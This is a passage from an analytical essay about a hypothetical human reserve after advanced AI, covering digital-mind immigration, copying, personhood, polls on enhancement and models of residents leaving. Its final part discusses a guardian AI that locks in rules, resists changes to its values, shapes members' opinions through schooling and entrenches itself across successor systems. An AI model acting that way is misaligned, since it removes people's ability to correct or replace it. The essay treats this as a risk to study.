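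Some digital minds may need refuge. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could secretly imprison, copy or murder a digital mind inside a private computer, and that software piracy could amount to kidnapping. The 1951 Refugee Convention forbids states from returning refugees to places where their lives or freedom would be in danger because of, for example, their religion or political opinions. An upload who had escaped from an owner planning to experiment on a thousand copies of him would need similar protection. But the reserve could protect him without housing him inside, by running him on a guarded computer at the boundary, so the danger he faces is a better argument for sheltering him than for letting him live in the reserve.

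An upload who was once a member can also claim the human right of return, if a court accepts that he is the same person. That claim is stronger for someone who never chose to leave. Suppose a member falls ill on a trip outside, and doctors scan her brain without her consent as she dies. The upload took no severance payment and made no agreement that the reserve could hold her to.

### Reasons to keep them out

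The fear that *Sanctuary for Humans* aims to remove could return if members lived alongside much abler digital minds, even kind ones. Fear alone is a poor reason to exclude digital minds, since people have often feared human minorities, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. The comparison is weaker if the digital minds really are more powerful than the members.

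A more capable resident could take over the reserve without breaking any law. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a mind could spend nearly three subjective years preparing its next offer while Ruth considered the first one for a day. It could outbid her neighbours for land and persuade the other residents to vote for it. A guardian could stop assaults easily enough, but it could stop persuasion only by controlling what residents said to one another.

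Copying would be a danger even if every newcomer were only as clever as a human. If one mind and all its copies were duplicated every day, there would be 1,024 minds after ten days and about 8.6 billion after 33, more than the eight billion people now alive. With yearly duplication, reaching that number would take 33 years. Each running copy needs hardware, so the population could grow that fast only if the computers already existed or factories could build them quickly.

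With equal votes, the copies would have a majority on day 33 and could rewrite the admission rules. They might well vote alike because they would remember the same life. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that if every running AI had a vote, the digital beings that copied themselves fastest would hold most of the power. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share one vote with them. This would protect the existing majority, but a copy that had lived apart for fifty years would still have only a fraction of a vote, while a human child would get a full vote at 18.

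Equal incomes would fail soon afterwards. Suppose a fixed fund pays each of its eight billion members $1 million a year, the starting figure in *AI 2040*. If the copies get equal shares, everyone's annual income falls below $500,000 by day 33 and to about $900 by day 43.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Disabled people in many countries receive benefits that others do not, because they need more, and humans could receive more than digital minds for the same reason. This is a good answer for a stable population, but larger payments to humans would only briefly protect their share if digital minds copied themselves rapidly. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that supports one human could support 120 digital minds. If the fund paid each human 120 times as much as each digital mind,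 the copies would claim half of it on day 40 instead of day 33.

Super-beneficiaries could claim most of the resources even without copying themselves. Engineers might build minds that never get bored with a pleasure, or that feel more joy than a brain can produce. On theories that equate wellbeing with getting what one wants, they could also build minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. If the reserve spent its money where it would produce the most wellbeing, Ruth's share would go to minds like these. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian view implies that humans should hand over everything and die out once they are no longer useful.

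Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. Utilitarians would lose almost nothing, and humans might be over 90% as well off as if they had everything, because a digital economy would be so rich. By mass, the Earth is about a thirtieth of 0.01% of the Solar System, so a reserve that kept super-beneficiaries out would deprive them of very little, provided they could use the rest. To make the agreement last, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it, but they worry about engineering minds to consent. Moravec's hedge raises the same worry, because the copy that stays has been altered to want to stay.

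### Clubs, families and open borders

Political philosophers have long argued about whether a community may choose its members. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer compared countries to clubs, which decide whom to admit, and to families, which have duties to relatives living elsewhere. He thought communities needed some control over who joined in order to keep a distinctive way of life.

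Wellman gave a different argument in *Immigration and freedom of association* (2008). *Immigration and the "right to exclude"* (2012) summarises its three premises: a legitimate state may govern itself, self-government includes freedom of association, and freedom of association includes the right not to associate. Wellman concludes that such a state may refuse even the neediest applicants if it meets its duties to them in other ways, such as helping them where they live. Seglow, in *The Ethics of Immigration*, rejects arguments for border control that rest on the value of political communities or on associations' right to exclude.

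In *Aliens and Citizens*, Carens (1987) argued for open borders and compared citizenship of a rich country to a feudal privilege, since people inherit both. He based his conclusion on three theories. On Robert Nozick's view, a state exists mainly to protect people's rights, so it may not stop a landowner from inviting a foreigner onto her land. On John Rawls's view, fair rules are those people would choose without knowing their own place in the world, and such people would want to be free to move. Utilitarians give migrants' welfare the same weight as everyone else's.

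Citizens of a large country are mostly strangers, which weakens Wellman's comparison with private associations. His argument is stronger for a reserve facing newcomers who could outvote the current members within weeks. But the right he defends, freedom of association, belongs to the members. If they voted to admit Owen and the guardian refused on the founders' orders, the guardian would violate that right.

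Walzer also allowed exceptions. He thought communities should help strangers in urgent need when helping would be only a small burden. He discussed Australia's old whites-only immigration policy and concluded that a country with far more land than it needed might have to choose between giving up land and admitting outsiders who needed it. A reserve that claimed both the Earth and the asteroids, but left the asteroids unused, would face a similar choice.

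Carens's point about privilege applies only in part, because he was thinking of poor migrants and many digital minds might be richer than anyone in the reserve. It does apply to the poorer minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe, whose wages have fallen to the cost of running them because they compete with so many copies. If super-beneficiaries sought entry, the utilitarian argument could go much further than admitting them and favour giving them the whole reserve.

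Carens accepts limits on immigration if there is good evidence that it would destroy public order. Daily doubling would meet that test, but one upload running at human speed would not. Under his thesis, as quoted in Pomona College's *Open Borders* (2022), newcomers are also subject to "the sorts of constraints that bind current citizens". Members of a reserve already live under limits on enhancement, so Carens could accept the same limits for Owen. Walzer's concern for relatives also supports admitting him. Carens and Walzer would still disagree about a harmless digital mind with no ties to anyone inside.

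### Terms of entry

The reserve could choose among at least six terms, or combine several.

| Term | How the guardian could check it | What it costs the entrant |
|---|---|---|
| One biological body per mind | Examine the body at the boundary and search the reserve for other copies | His speed, and possibly his life if the transfer does not preserve him |
| No copying | Inspect every computer in the reserve that could run a mind | His backups, so an accident could kill him |
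| Capacity ceiling | Limit the speed and memory of the hardware he runs on | Abilities, and any memories that do not fit |
| Quota | Count entrants against a register | A wait, which feels longer to a faster mind |
| Visits without a vote | Record arrivals and departures | A permanent home and any say over the rules |
| Remote contact only | Monitor the connection | Physical contact with the people inside |

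Copying is hard to rule out, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists anywhere in the universe. The reserve could search for copies on computers inside it by adopting Bostrom and Shulman's proposal for private computers, in which a digital inspector examines a machine, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then deletes its memory of everything else. The inspector's source code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. For copies outside, the reserve could register one running copy of Owen and refuse entry to the others.

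The register would need a rule for counting digital minds. *Futures with Digital Minds* mentions programs that run in parallel, merge or erase memories, move between machines, or lie dormant for long periods. The reserve would have to decide whether an inactive backup of Owen counted as a second person, and whether someone restored from the backup after a fire would keep Owen's place.

A robot body might be easier to check than a biological one. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) think a robot may be easier to certify as the same individual over time if its own hardware stores its memories and does all its thinking, serves no other system and cannot be backed up. Such a robot could also have a processor that never runs faster than a brain. This limit would be more reliable than an ability test, though the mind might still persuade someone to give it more computing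 power.

Owen could lose part of himself by slowing down. After six years outside at a hundred times human speed, he would have six centuries of memories, which might not fit in a human-sized memory. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a digital mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. This would protect Owen from a change that left him unable to regret it. But it would require a second Owen, so a reserve that banned copying would need to make an exception or let him do this outside.

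Quotas are useful only if the reserve also controls copying. If it admitted 1,000 minds and their number doubled daily, they would outnumber eight billion people in 23 days. Cutting the quota to one would delay this by only ten days.

Visits let Owen see Ruth without giving him power over her neighbours. Walzer opposed permanently denying guest workers citizenship, because they had to obey laws they had no say in making. According to Pomona College, the economist Branko Milanovic apparently prefers to admit many more migrants without full citizenship, so that they gain from working in rich countries while the hosts worry less about their culture. His argument fits a week's visit better than permanent residence. If Owen stayed for thirty years, Walzer's objection would apply, though the reserve could give him one vote to share with any copies of himself.

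Remote contact is the easiest option for the reserve, but it does not prevent persuasion. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people who deal with extremely persuasive AIs might use special interfaces or have their own guardian AI. Ruth's guardian could warn her if someone was manipulating her. Calls would also be frustrating for Owen. At a hundred times human speed, he would experience a two-second pause in Ruth's speech as more than three minutes. He might be tempted to build a simulation of his mother that answered faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that governments could ban simulating living people without their consent.

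A returning upload could be admitted in stages under these terms. Owen might begin with calls, then visit in a robot body that runs at human speed, and apply for residence after several visits without trouble. If there were ten Owens, they could take turns visiting, but they would have to agree on which one moved in. A stranger could follow the same path if a member sponsored it, with fewer places available and a longer trial. Minds too powerful for anyone to inspect reliably would be limited to calls.

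### Legal standing for AI systems

These terms would be worth little to Owen if he could not sue the reserve for breaking them. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia, and Tokyo gave online "residency" to a chatbot. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) calls these publicity stunts. It argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

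Chesterman distinguishes two reasons for granting personhood, convenience and moral worth. Companies have it for convenience. He fears that AI companies would use personhood for their systems to avoid liability, since someone injured by a self-driving car could win damages from the car and find that it owned nothing. He thinks moral worth does not yet justify personhood for AI. His worry about liability applies less to Owen, who is not a company's product. If Owen were conscious, the argument from moral worth would also be much stronger for him than for current AI.

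Alexander and Simon distinguish corporate persons, which a state creates and may dissolve, from natural persons, whose fundamental rights it must recognise. Owen would need to be a natural person to be safe from dissolution. Alexander and Simon suggest that to qualify, an AI might need to reason, act autonomously, remain the same individual over time, be conscious, behave morally and keep promises. They judge that today's language models do not qualify. Keeping promises matters especially at a reserve's boundary, because a mind that agreed not to copy itself might later edit out its wish to comply.

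Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have opposed rights for AI, partly because such rights might prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply that US law would allow a dangerous AI person to be suspended after a fair procedure, as it allows quarantine. If someone saves the system's complete state, suspending it restricts its liberty but does not end its existence.

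If a reserve suspected an upload of copying himself, it could enforce its terms by pausing him until a court heard the case. Alexander and Simon point out that a human prisoner loses part of his life in detention, whereas a paused system can resume where it stopped. Owen would still lose time with Ruth, who would go on ageing, so the court would need a strict deadline.

### A right to leave permanently

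A digital mind might want to escape its situation altogether by being switched off, but anyone with a saved copy could start it again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore suggests considering a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would forbid people to reload copies that had objected to being reloaded. It also suggests requiring that conscious digital minds be able to say they want to leave.

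Suppose a hospital in the reserve employs a digital nurse. On Friday she says that she never wants to run again, so the hospital deletes her and loads the copy it saved on Monday, which has not objected. If she reaches the same decision every Friday, the hospital can get four days' work from her each week indefinitely. A ban on running minds that object would therefore also have to cover earlier copies, at least those likely to make the same decision. But Monday's nurse might want to live, in which case Friday's objection would decide for her, and the hospital could ask her only by running her again.

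AI systems have begun to write rules on such questions when researchers ask them to draft laws. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) found rules on consent in 35 of 40 drafting sessions. Thirteen clauses, from eleven sessions, covered returning a mind to an earlier saved state. Several gave the AI a right to this, while others prohibited it without the AI's consent. None addressed whether a mind's consent still binds it after someone has restored, split or rewritten it.

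Owen could run into that problem soon after arriving. Suppose he accepts the reserve's terms on Tuesday, his computer fails on Wednesday, and technicians restore him from Monday's file, so he has no memory of agreeing. The reserve should ask him again and let him leave if he refuses, without treating his refusal as a breach. When he leaves, it should either give him every file of his mind that it holds or destroy them, since otherwise it could keep running him after he left. A guardian could search the reserve's computers for stray copies, but Owen could never be sure that nobody outside the reserve had kept one.

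## Estimates of how many people would stay

Rules about who may enter will not matter much if nearly everyone inside chooses to leave. No pollster seems to have asked whether people would live in a human reserve. The closest evidence comes from polls about brain implants, very long lives and mind uploading, which give some idea of who would be tempted to leave first. The number of people left after two centuries depends on how many change their minds each year. Polls do not measure that, but a simple model can show how much it affects the number who stay.

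### What people say about brain implants

The most detailed survey is Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, which covered 10,260 American adults (Vanian 2022, *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains*). Pew asked about a surgically implanted chip that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately, and 78% said they would not want one, while 20% said they would. About two-thirds had turned down a similar chip in Pew's 2016 survey, which had a sample of 4,726 according to Digital Trends. Pew changed the wording between the surveys, so the rise in refusals may not be real.

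Support depended heavily on what the implant was for. It was 77% for helping paralysed people to move and 64% for treating mental decline in old age. For turning thoughts into text, which is what Ruth's implant does, 32% were in favour and 34% against.

People's answers also depended on how the enhancement would be done. When Pew Research Center asked about faster and more accurate thinking without mentioning a chip, 47% said they would be excited. That question was about giving the ability to "some people", so it does not measure how many wanted it for themselves. Brain chips would be more acceptable without surgery, according to 53%, and 59% said the same if users could turn the effects on and off. Vanian reported the 59% as six in ten Americans being willing to consider an implant. That overstates the result, since a person can find a technology more acceptable and still not want it.

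Polls elsewhere give similar results. In a YouGov survey of 17 countries and territories, 20% of respondents would consider a brain chip (25% of men and 15% of women), according to Simeon (2024), in *Computer chip technology*. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices*, from November 2026, reports that 39% of 500 American consumers were interested in using noninvasive devices for sleep, focus or mood. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in new technology, ran that survey, so the figure deserves less weight than Pew's.

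### Living forever, or living as an upload

The way an offer of immortality is described can greatly change how people respond. In Theos/Faraday's *Science & Religion* (2022), 19% of 5,153 people said they would like to live forever if scientists could engineer it, and 60% said they would not. YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?* asked Britons about living forever without ageing, with their bodies at whatever age they liked best and their mental abilities intact, and 41% said yes and 42% said no. People answering the first question could imagine centuries of frailty, while an upload clinic would advertise something much closer to the second.

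In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, the psychologists Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues studied reactions to a short story about uploading. In the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy each one to a computer. His body then collapses and he wakes up in the computer. Across four studies with 952 participants, science fiction fans and people who were anxious about death approved of this more than others did. People who cared a lot about moral purity or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters were more likely to condemn it.

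One of the four studies tested whether it mattered where the scientist's mind went. At a public library in Espoo, Finland, 160 people read versions in which it went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Their answers did not differ detectably between versions, though with about 40 readers per version the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

The later study *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,007 participants to rate their approval of the scientist's decision from 1 to 7. The average was 4.58 among people who thought nothing survives death, 4.21 among the unsure and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife. All three are close to the midpoint of 4, so on average participants neither strongly approved nor strongly disapproved. About two-thirds of the participants were atheists or agnostics, so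 a more religious public would probably approve less.

These experiments measure whether people think the scientist behaved morally, but someone could approve of his choice and never make it herself. The 2023 story also had the body die so that nobody would imagine two copies of the same man. Its ratings therefore don't measure what people think of a scan that leaves the brain intact.

Uploading may appeal more than living forever in a body. Mou (2025), in *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality*, asked 462 young Chinese adults to write down their reactions to both. Physical immortality drew the most negative responses, while reactions to digital immortality were more mixed.

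### Why a refusal today predicts little

Many of the people who refused Pew's chip expected it to be dangerous. About half of all respondents thought unwanted changes to the brain would happen "a lot", and 78% thought the chips would be used before their health effects were fully understood. A woman who refused for these reasons might still accept a safe chip that her sister had received ten years ago and still recommended.

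American opinion of in vitro fertilisation changed between 1969 and 1978. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought it was against God's will. The first baby conceived that way was born healthy in 1978, and in a poll that year more than half said they would use the method if they were married and could not otherwise have children.

People also adopt technologies that worry them. In May 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 64% of American adults thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. Yet 65% had used a chatbot or similar language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Pew's respondents expected something similar with implants, since 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get one if they became widespread. Similarly, 73% thought most parents would feel pressure to have embryos edited against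 disease, though 49% said they would not want this for their own baby.

People who know more about a technology sometimes like it less. Pew Research Center found that, among people who knew a lot about the algorithms social media companies use to find false information, 47% thought them bad for society and 40% good. People who knew less were more positive. More people may also express interest in something than act on it. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) found that 20% of 1,487 people were interested in signing up to have their bodies frozen after death, far more than the number of actual cases would suggest.

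A poll also measures what people want at one time, while residents of a reserve with an open exit could decide to leave on any day for centuries. Suppose everyone chooses to stay this year, and each year afterwards 1% of those still inside change their minds and leave. A poll in the first year would find that nobody wanted to go, but half would have left within 70 years.

### A model of leaving and returning

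Suppose first that people in the reserve age, die and have children as they do now. Each couple has *c* children, and a share *d* of each generation leaves for good before having any. Each generation is then *c*(1 − *d*)/2 times the size of the one before. With two children per couple and a tenth leaving, that factor is 0.9, so the population halves after *n* generations, where

0.9ⁿ = 0.5, or *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6.

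At 30 years per generation, this takes about 200 years. A slightly higher birth rate, 2.22 children per couple, would prevent it by replacing everyone who left. The Amish lose a larger share of each generation and still grow quickly because they have large families. A low birth rate is more dangerous than letting people leave. If couples had 1.5 children, as in many rich countries today, the reserve would halve in 2.4 generations even if nobody left.

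If medicine has stopped ageing, nobody is born or dies, and 0.1% of members leave each year, the population halves when 0.999ᵗ = 0.5, which takes about 693 years. A reserve that started with six billion people would take about 12,700 years to fall to 18,000, which by Yudkowsky's reasoning would still be enough people to claim the whole Earth.

Letting people return changes the result completely. Keep the assumption that nobody is born or dies, and let *x* be the share of all the original members who are inside. Each year 1% of insiders leave and 0.25% of outsiders come back, so the next year's share is

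*x* − 0.01*x* + 0.0025(1 − *x*).

The share stops changing when departures equal returns:

0.01*x* = 0.0025(1 − *x*)

0.0125*x* = 0.0025

*x* = 0.2.

The share of people inside therefore settles at a fifth, wherever they started. If everyone begins in the reserve, 60% are still there after 55 years and 26% after 200. With eight billion people, 1.6 billion would eventually live inside, and 16 million would cross the boundary in each direction every year. The average stay inside would last 100 years and the average absence 400, so nearly everyone would live on both sides at some point.

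Founders who wanted a large population might still prefer to ban return, because people would think harder before leaving. Suppose a ban cut departures from 1% a year to 0.1%. The reserve with the ban would have more residents for about 1,600 years. After that, it would fall below a fifth of its original population and keep shrinking toward zero, while the reserve that allowed return would hold steady at about a fifth.

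The model counts each original member once. If leavers copied themselves, a reserve that admitted 0.25% of all outsiders would soon overflow, so it would have to hold one place for each person who had left. The model also assumes that leavers are as likely to return after three centuries as after three years. Some would surely lose the wish to return to a human body, and if the return rate fell towards zero, the reserve's population would too.

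### When some families are harder to tempt

So far everyone in the model has been equally likely to leave. Suppose instead that half the families are restless and lose 19% of each generation, while the other half are settled and lose 1%. The average at the start is still 10%. People marry within their own group, and each couple has two children, who are as likely to leave as their parents were. A population of 1,000 would then change as follows.

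| Generations | Total if everyone is alike | Restless | Settled | Total if families differ | Share of the next generation that will leave if families differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 7 | 478 | 114 | 466 | 580 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 122 | 7 | 409 | 416 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | 303 | 303 | 1% |

In the table, the people who remain are harder to tempt away because the restless families have left, not because anyone has become more content. If settled families also had slightly more than two children, the reserve would start growing again.

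The effect depends on children taking after their parents. If settled couples' children were as likely to be restless as anyone else's, a tenth of each generation would leave and the reserve would shrink as before. Real families are somewhere between full resemblance and none.

The surveys suggest that religious families might be more likely to stay. Among highly religious Americans, 81% told Pew Research Center that widespread use of brain chips for faster thinking would be meddling with nature, compared with half of those with low religious commitment. A reserve might therefore become more religious over time. A poll in the twentieth generation would find almost everyone happy to stay, but this would not show that the founders had treated people fairly, because most of the descendants who might have complained would be living elsewhere.

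The temptation to leave could also grow faster than people's resistance to it. The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* compares people with Spiegelman's monster, a strand of RNA that copied itself in a test tube and shed whatever it did not need there, until it outcompeted the original. The essay argues that as technology removes the constraints people live under, they will be tempted to discard traits they no longer need, and anyone who refuses may lose out to those who accept. If the offers outside the reserve improved every decade, even settled families might begin to leave.

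### Bostrom's two ways of being outcompeted

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways such competition might end. In one, uploads buy arithmetic, language and eventually decision-making from specialist software because doing these things themselves is less efficient, until nobody conscious is left to enjoy the wealth. In the other, minds are still conscious but do dull work without a break. Bostrom contrasts both with "eudaemonic" agents, who are conscious and still do things like joking, dancing and raising children for their own sake.

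Eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted in two senses. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth steadily falls. A working guardian could prevent the first outcome for a reserve's members, but the second comes with living in a reserve. If a reserve of constant size began with half of all minds and the number outside doubled every year, its share would be below 0.1% after ten years. Bostrom thinks even the second outcome would be a disaster, because the competitors would use up resources that eudaemonic agents could have spent on better lives.

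Bostrom also doubts that such a population would keep its values. Some members, or their children, would occasionally cross over to the competing type, and at least as many would have to cross back to offset the loss. The exit-and-return model reaches that balance with 16 million people moving each way, but only because it assumes that a fixed share of outsiders always wants to return. The competitors he describes would have little reason to return, since they no longer care about what a reserve exists to protect.

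One remedy would be to stop competing types from arising. Bostrom thinks this might require a completely static society that banned personal experiments, enhancement and social reorganisation, and he calls such a "fossilized" world intrinsically undesirable. The remedy would also fail if anyone in the original population already wanted to multiply at all costs. A reserve that people can leave partly escapes the objection to a static society, because they can experiment elsewhere. But if people who like to experiment keep leaving, the reserve could become nearly as static without a ban.

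Bostrom prefers to change what succeeds, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. He argues that only a singleton, which has no rivals, could keep this up. A smaller power that spent its income on music and parenting would fall behind rivals that spent theirs on growth, and would eventually have to copy them or be pushed aside. Moravec's Earth is a smaller power because its laws stop at its boundary. Yudkowsky's Sysop would be a singleton because its rules would bind everyone in the Solar System.

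This argument assumes that the most efficient minds would be unconscious or joyless, would want the same resources as everyone else, and would be able to take them. Bostrom says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition leads to unconscious or joyless minds. He allows that eudaemonic agents might join a winning alliance whose members could prove that they would never desert it. He regards such an alliance as a kind of singleton, however, and says that a singleton could become a permanent oppressor.

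Leaving the reserve also differs from crossing over in Bostrom's sense. If Owen still jokes with his mother and plays the piano after uploading, he is as eudaemonic as he was before, and Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon. Michael Wilson's mailing-list reply, *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), suggested that competition would continue unless someone separated minds with subjective experience from minds without it. He called a division between uploads and "fleshers" a very primitive version of this. A human reserve makes that primitive division, so it groups Owen with the mindless outsourcers.

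### Whether an empty reserve has failed

Suppose after thousands of years the last member leaves. Nobody forced her out, she knew what she was choosing, and she could have come back.

On one view, the reserve has succeeded even if everyone leaves. Its purpose was to protect people who wanted to live as biological humans, and it did so for as long as there were any. A refugee camp does not fail when its residents all find homes they like better. Future members who will now never be born have lost nothing, because they do not exist. Keeping people inside for the sake of the species would treat them as exhibits, like the humans in Tegmark's zoo.

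The opposing view starts from an argument by Bostrom. A million people may all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each realises that her own choices hardly affect whether they will. They all spend their resources on other things, and nobody gets the future she wanted. A reserve could empty in the same way. Suppose it has 1,000 members, and each would gain 10 units of wellbeing by leaving. Because they all care whether the community survives, each departure costs all 1,000 of them, including the person who leaves, 0.1 units each. Anyone who decides alone therefore gains 9.9 units by leaving. But if all 1,000 leave, each loses 100 units in exchange for the 10 she gained, and ends up 90 units worse off than if everyone had stayed.

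People who leave late or never can also be made worse off by other people's choices. As others freely leave, a village of 300 can lose its doctor, its school and most of a young woman's possible husbands before she has decided whether to stay. She may then leave because staying has become lonely, even though she wanted the life that the village offered before the others left.

In the same discussion of Bostrom's paper, Peter McCluskey asked whether anyone should be upset by an outcome that fully informed people would choose. Wilson answered that being fully informed is harder than it sounds. If a question is too complicated for someone to work out herself, a more intelligent being has to explain it or decide for her, and something she would have valued may disappear without her noticing. Members deciding whether to upload would depend on a guardian or a clinic in this way.

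Whether an empty reserve has failed depends partly on what its founders promised. It has not failed if they promised safety to people who wanted to stay human, as *Sanctuary for Humans* roughly does, but it has if they promised that biological humans would always exist. The objection about lonely villagers applies in both cases, but it does not justify stopping anyone from leaving. The reserve could pay for schools and doctors in shrinking villages and help scattered residents move closer together, much as Bostrom imagines people contributing to a conservation fund. It could also keep the land, seeds and frozen embryos after the last resident left, so that anyone who wanted to could live there again.

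## What happens if the rules can never be changed

If people in a reserve still aged and died, after about 120 years everyone there would be living under rules made before they were born. Countries cope with this by amending their laws. Where the law forbids amendment, people have often replaced the whole constitution. A guardian could stop people in a reserve from either amending their rules or replacing them.

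Writers on advanced AI call the result lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, defines a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was seriously uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). Under this definition, a rule can be locked in even if it can be amended. For example, the definition of "human" would be locked in if members could change it by a simple majority but almost certainly never would.

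### How a guardian could make a boundary permanent

For the rules never to change, the guardian's goals would have to stay the same. Human regimes change partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. A guardian need not die, and it could check its later versions against a stored original. It would also have a reason to resist correction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that any change to an AI's values would run counter to the values it is pursuing. A guardian that wants to keep uploads out would expect to let more of them in if its goals changed.

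Sooner or later a better system would replace the guardian, and the rule would have to survive the handover. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the same problem for a promise that American AI will never help to trample on other countries. Each system could refuse to help build a successor that would not keep the promise. Steering one system is already difficult, and the paper presumes that steering many generations would be harder. Even if each handover had a 99% chance of preserving the rule, the chance that it survived a hundred handovers would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per handover, it would be about 90%.

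The guardian must also have no competitor that could force it to change. A singleton meets this condition. So might one power among several, if technology made territory much easier to defend than to attack, because each power could then keep whatever it started with. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so no lock-in would last forever. But one that lasted that long would still be worth worrying about, since a billion years is more than 30 million human generations.

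Members who wanted a change would then have to get it past the guardian, which could refuse to carry out a vote for change or make sure that nobody ever voted for it. Forethought expects the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI to support their ruler, because the ruler will have designed them to. A guardian that ran the schools could produce similar support without genetic engineering, and this would be even easier if dissatisfied families had already left.

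Rules can become permanent without anyone planning it from the start. Forethought describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure for ten years use the time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. If each period is twice as long as the last, seven periods keep them in power for 1,270 years. Similarly, founders who feared infiltration might freeze a reserve's rules for only its first decade, but a guardian that used that decade to make itself irreplaceable could keep them frozen.

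### How a permanent line goes wrong

The definition may be mistaken. Suppose the founders exclude anyone with a wholly artificial brain because they believe such a brain cannot be conscious. The man whose neurons doctors replaced one by one has to leave. Two centuries later, scientists learn enough about consciousness to show that he was conscious all along. A parliament could apologise and change the law, but the guardian would go on expelling people like him, because the founders specified neurons in their order and left out the reason.

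Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, made a similar mistake when he left a fortune for a school for poor white orphan boys. His trustees followed the will for more than a century. The school admitted its first Black pupils in 1968, after a Supreme Court ruling and years of further litigation. Outside judges corrected Girard's rule about who could attend, but a reserve under a singleton would have no independent court to do this.

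Members' values may also change, much as Americans came to accept in vitro fertilisation. Suppose the founders adopted the genome test because they found embryo editing repugnant, but several generations later nearly everyone in the reserve thinks it cruel to let a child inherit early dementia. The guardian still sends away any child whose parents had the gene repaired, though none of her neighbours wants her to go. But values can also change for the worse. If members came to despise disabled people and voted to expel them, a rule that nobody could change would protect them.

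Technology may create cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose two sisters wear caps that link their brains for an hour each evening, and while linked they think as one person, far cleverer than either. Neither has an implant, an edited gene or a copy. If the capacity ceiling applies to each brain, the sisters comply, and so would ten thousand people linked in the same way. If it applies to each mind, the linked person exceeds it, and the guardian has to expel both sisters even though they are within the limit for the other 23 hours of the day.

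Courts already face cases like this. Robert Capato died of cancer in 2002, and 18 months later his widow gave birth to twins conceived with his frozen sperm. She claimed the benefits that American law gives to a dead worker's children. In *Astrue v. Capato* (2012) the Supreme Court applied provisions from 1939, when nobody could have conceived children this way, and upheld the government's refusal to pay. Congress can still amend the statute if it dislikes the result.

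### Why some promises should be irrevocable

*Sanctuary for Humans* aims to let people plan without fearing for their lives, but they would still be afraid if somebody could withdraw the promise next year. The weaker side also has the most to lose from any later bargaining. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse, shows why with an example about the United States and China.

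Each power has an even chance of winning control of 10,000 units of resources, and the loser is left with 1 unit. Both care about orders of magnitude, so moving from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as moving from 100 to 1,000. In mathematical terms, the value of *x* units is the logarithm of *x*. If a power would win with probability *p*, the guaranteed amount *x* that it values as much as the gamble satisfies

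ln *x* = *p* ln 10,000 + (1 − *p*) ln 1, so *x* = 10,000*ᵖ*.

At even odds, *x* is only 100, so each side would be much better off with a guaranteed 5,000. The table applies the same formula to uneven odds.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Most the weaker side could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 880 |
| 99.9% | 9,908 | 92 |

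Humans who founded a reserve while they still controlled most machines might bargain from the position in the first row. Their grandchildren, facing superintelligent neighbours, would be in the position in the last row or a worse one. According to Forethought, a fixed end date could also make the deal collapse early, because both sides might race for a stronger bargaining position as the date approached.

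This is a good argument for preventing outsiders from withdrawing the promise, but it does not require binding members as tightly. A bank that makes a fixed-rate loan may not raise the rate, but it can let the customer repay early. Similarly, a reserve could bind its neighbours forever while letting members relax their own limits.

Members might also be talked into giving up their protection. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests limiting the stake in early deals about future resources to perhaps 10% of a person's eventual claim. A reserve could let each generation give up at most a tenth of its land.

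### A kind master is still a master

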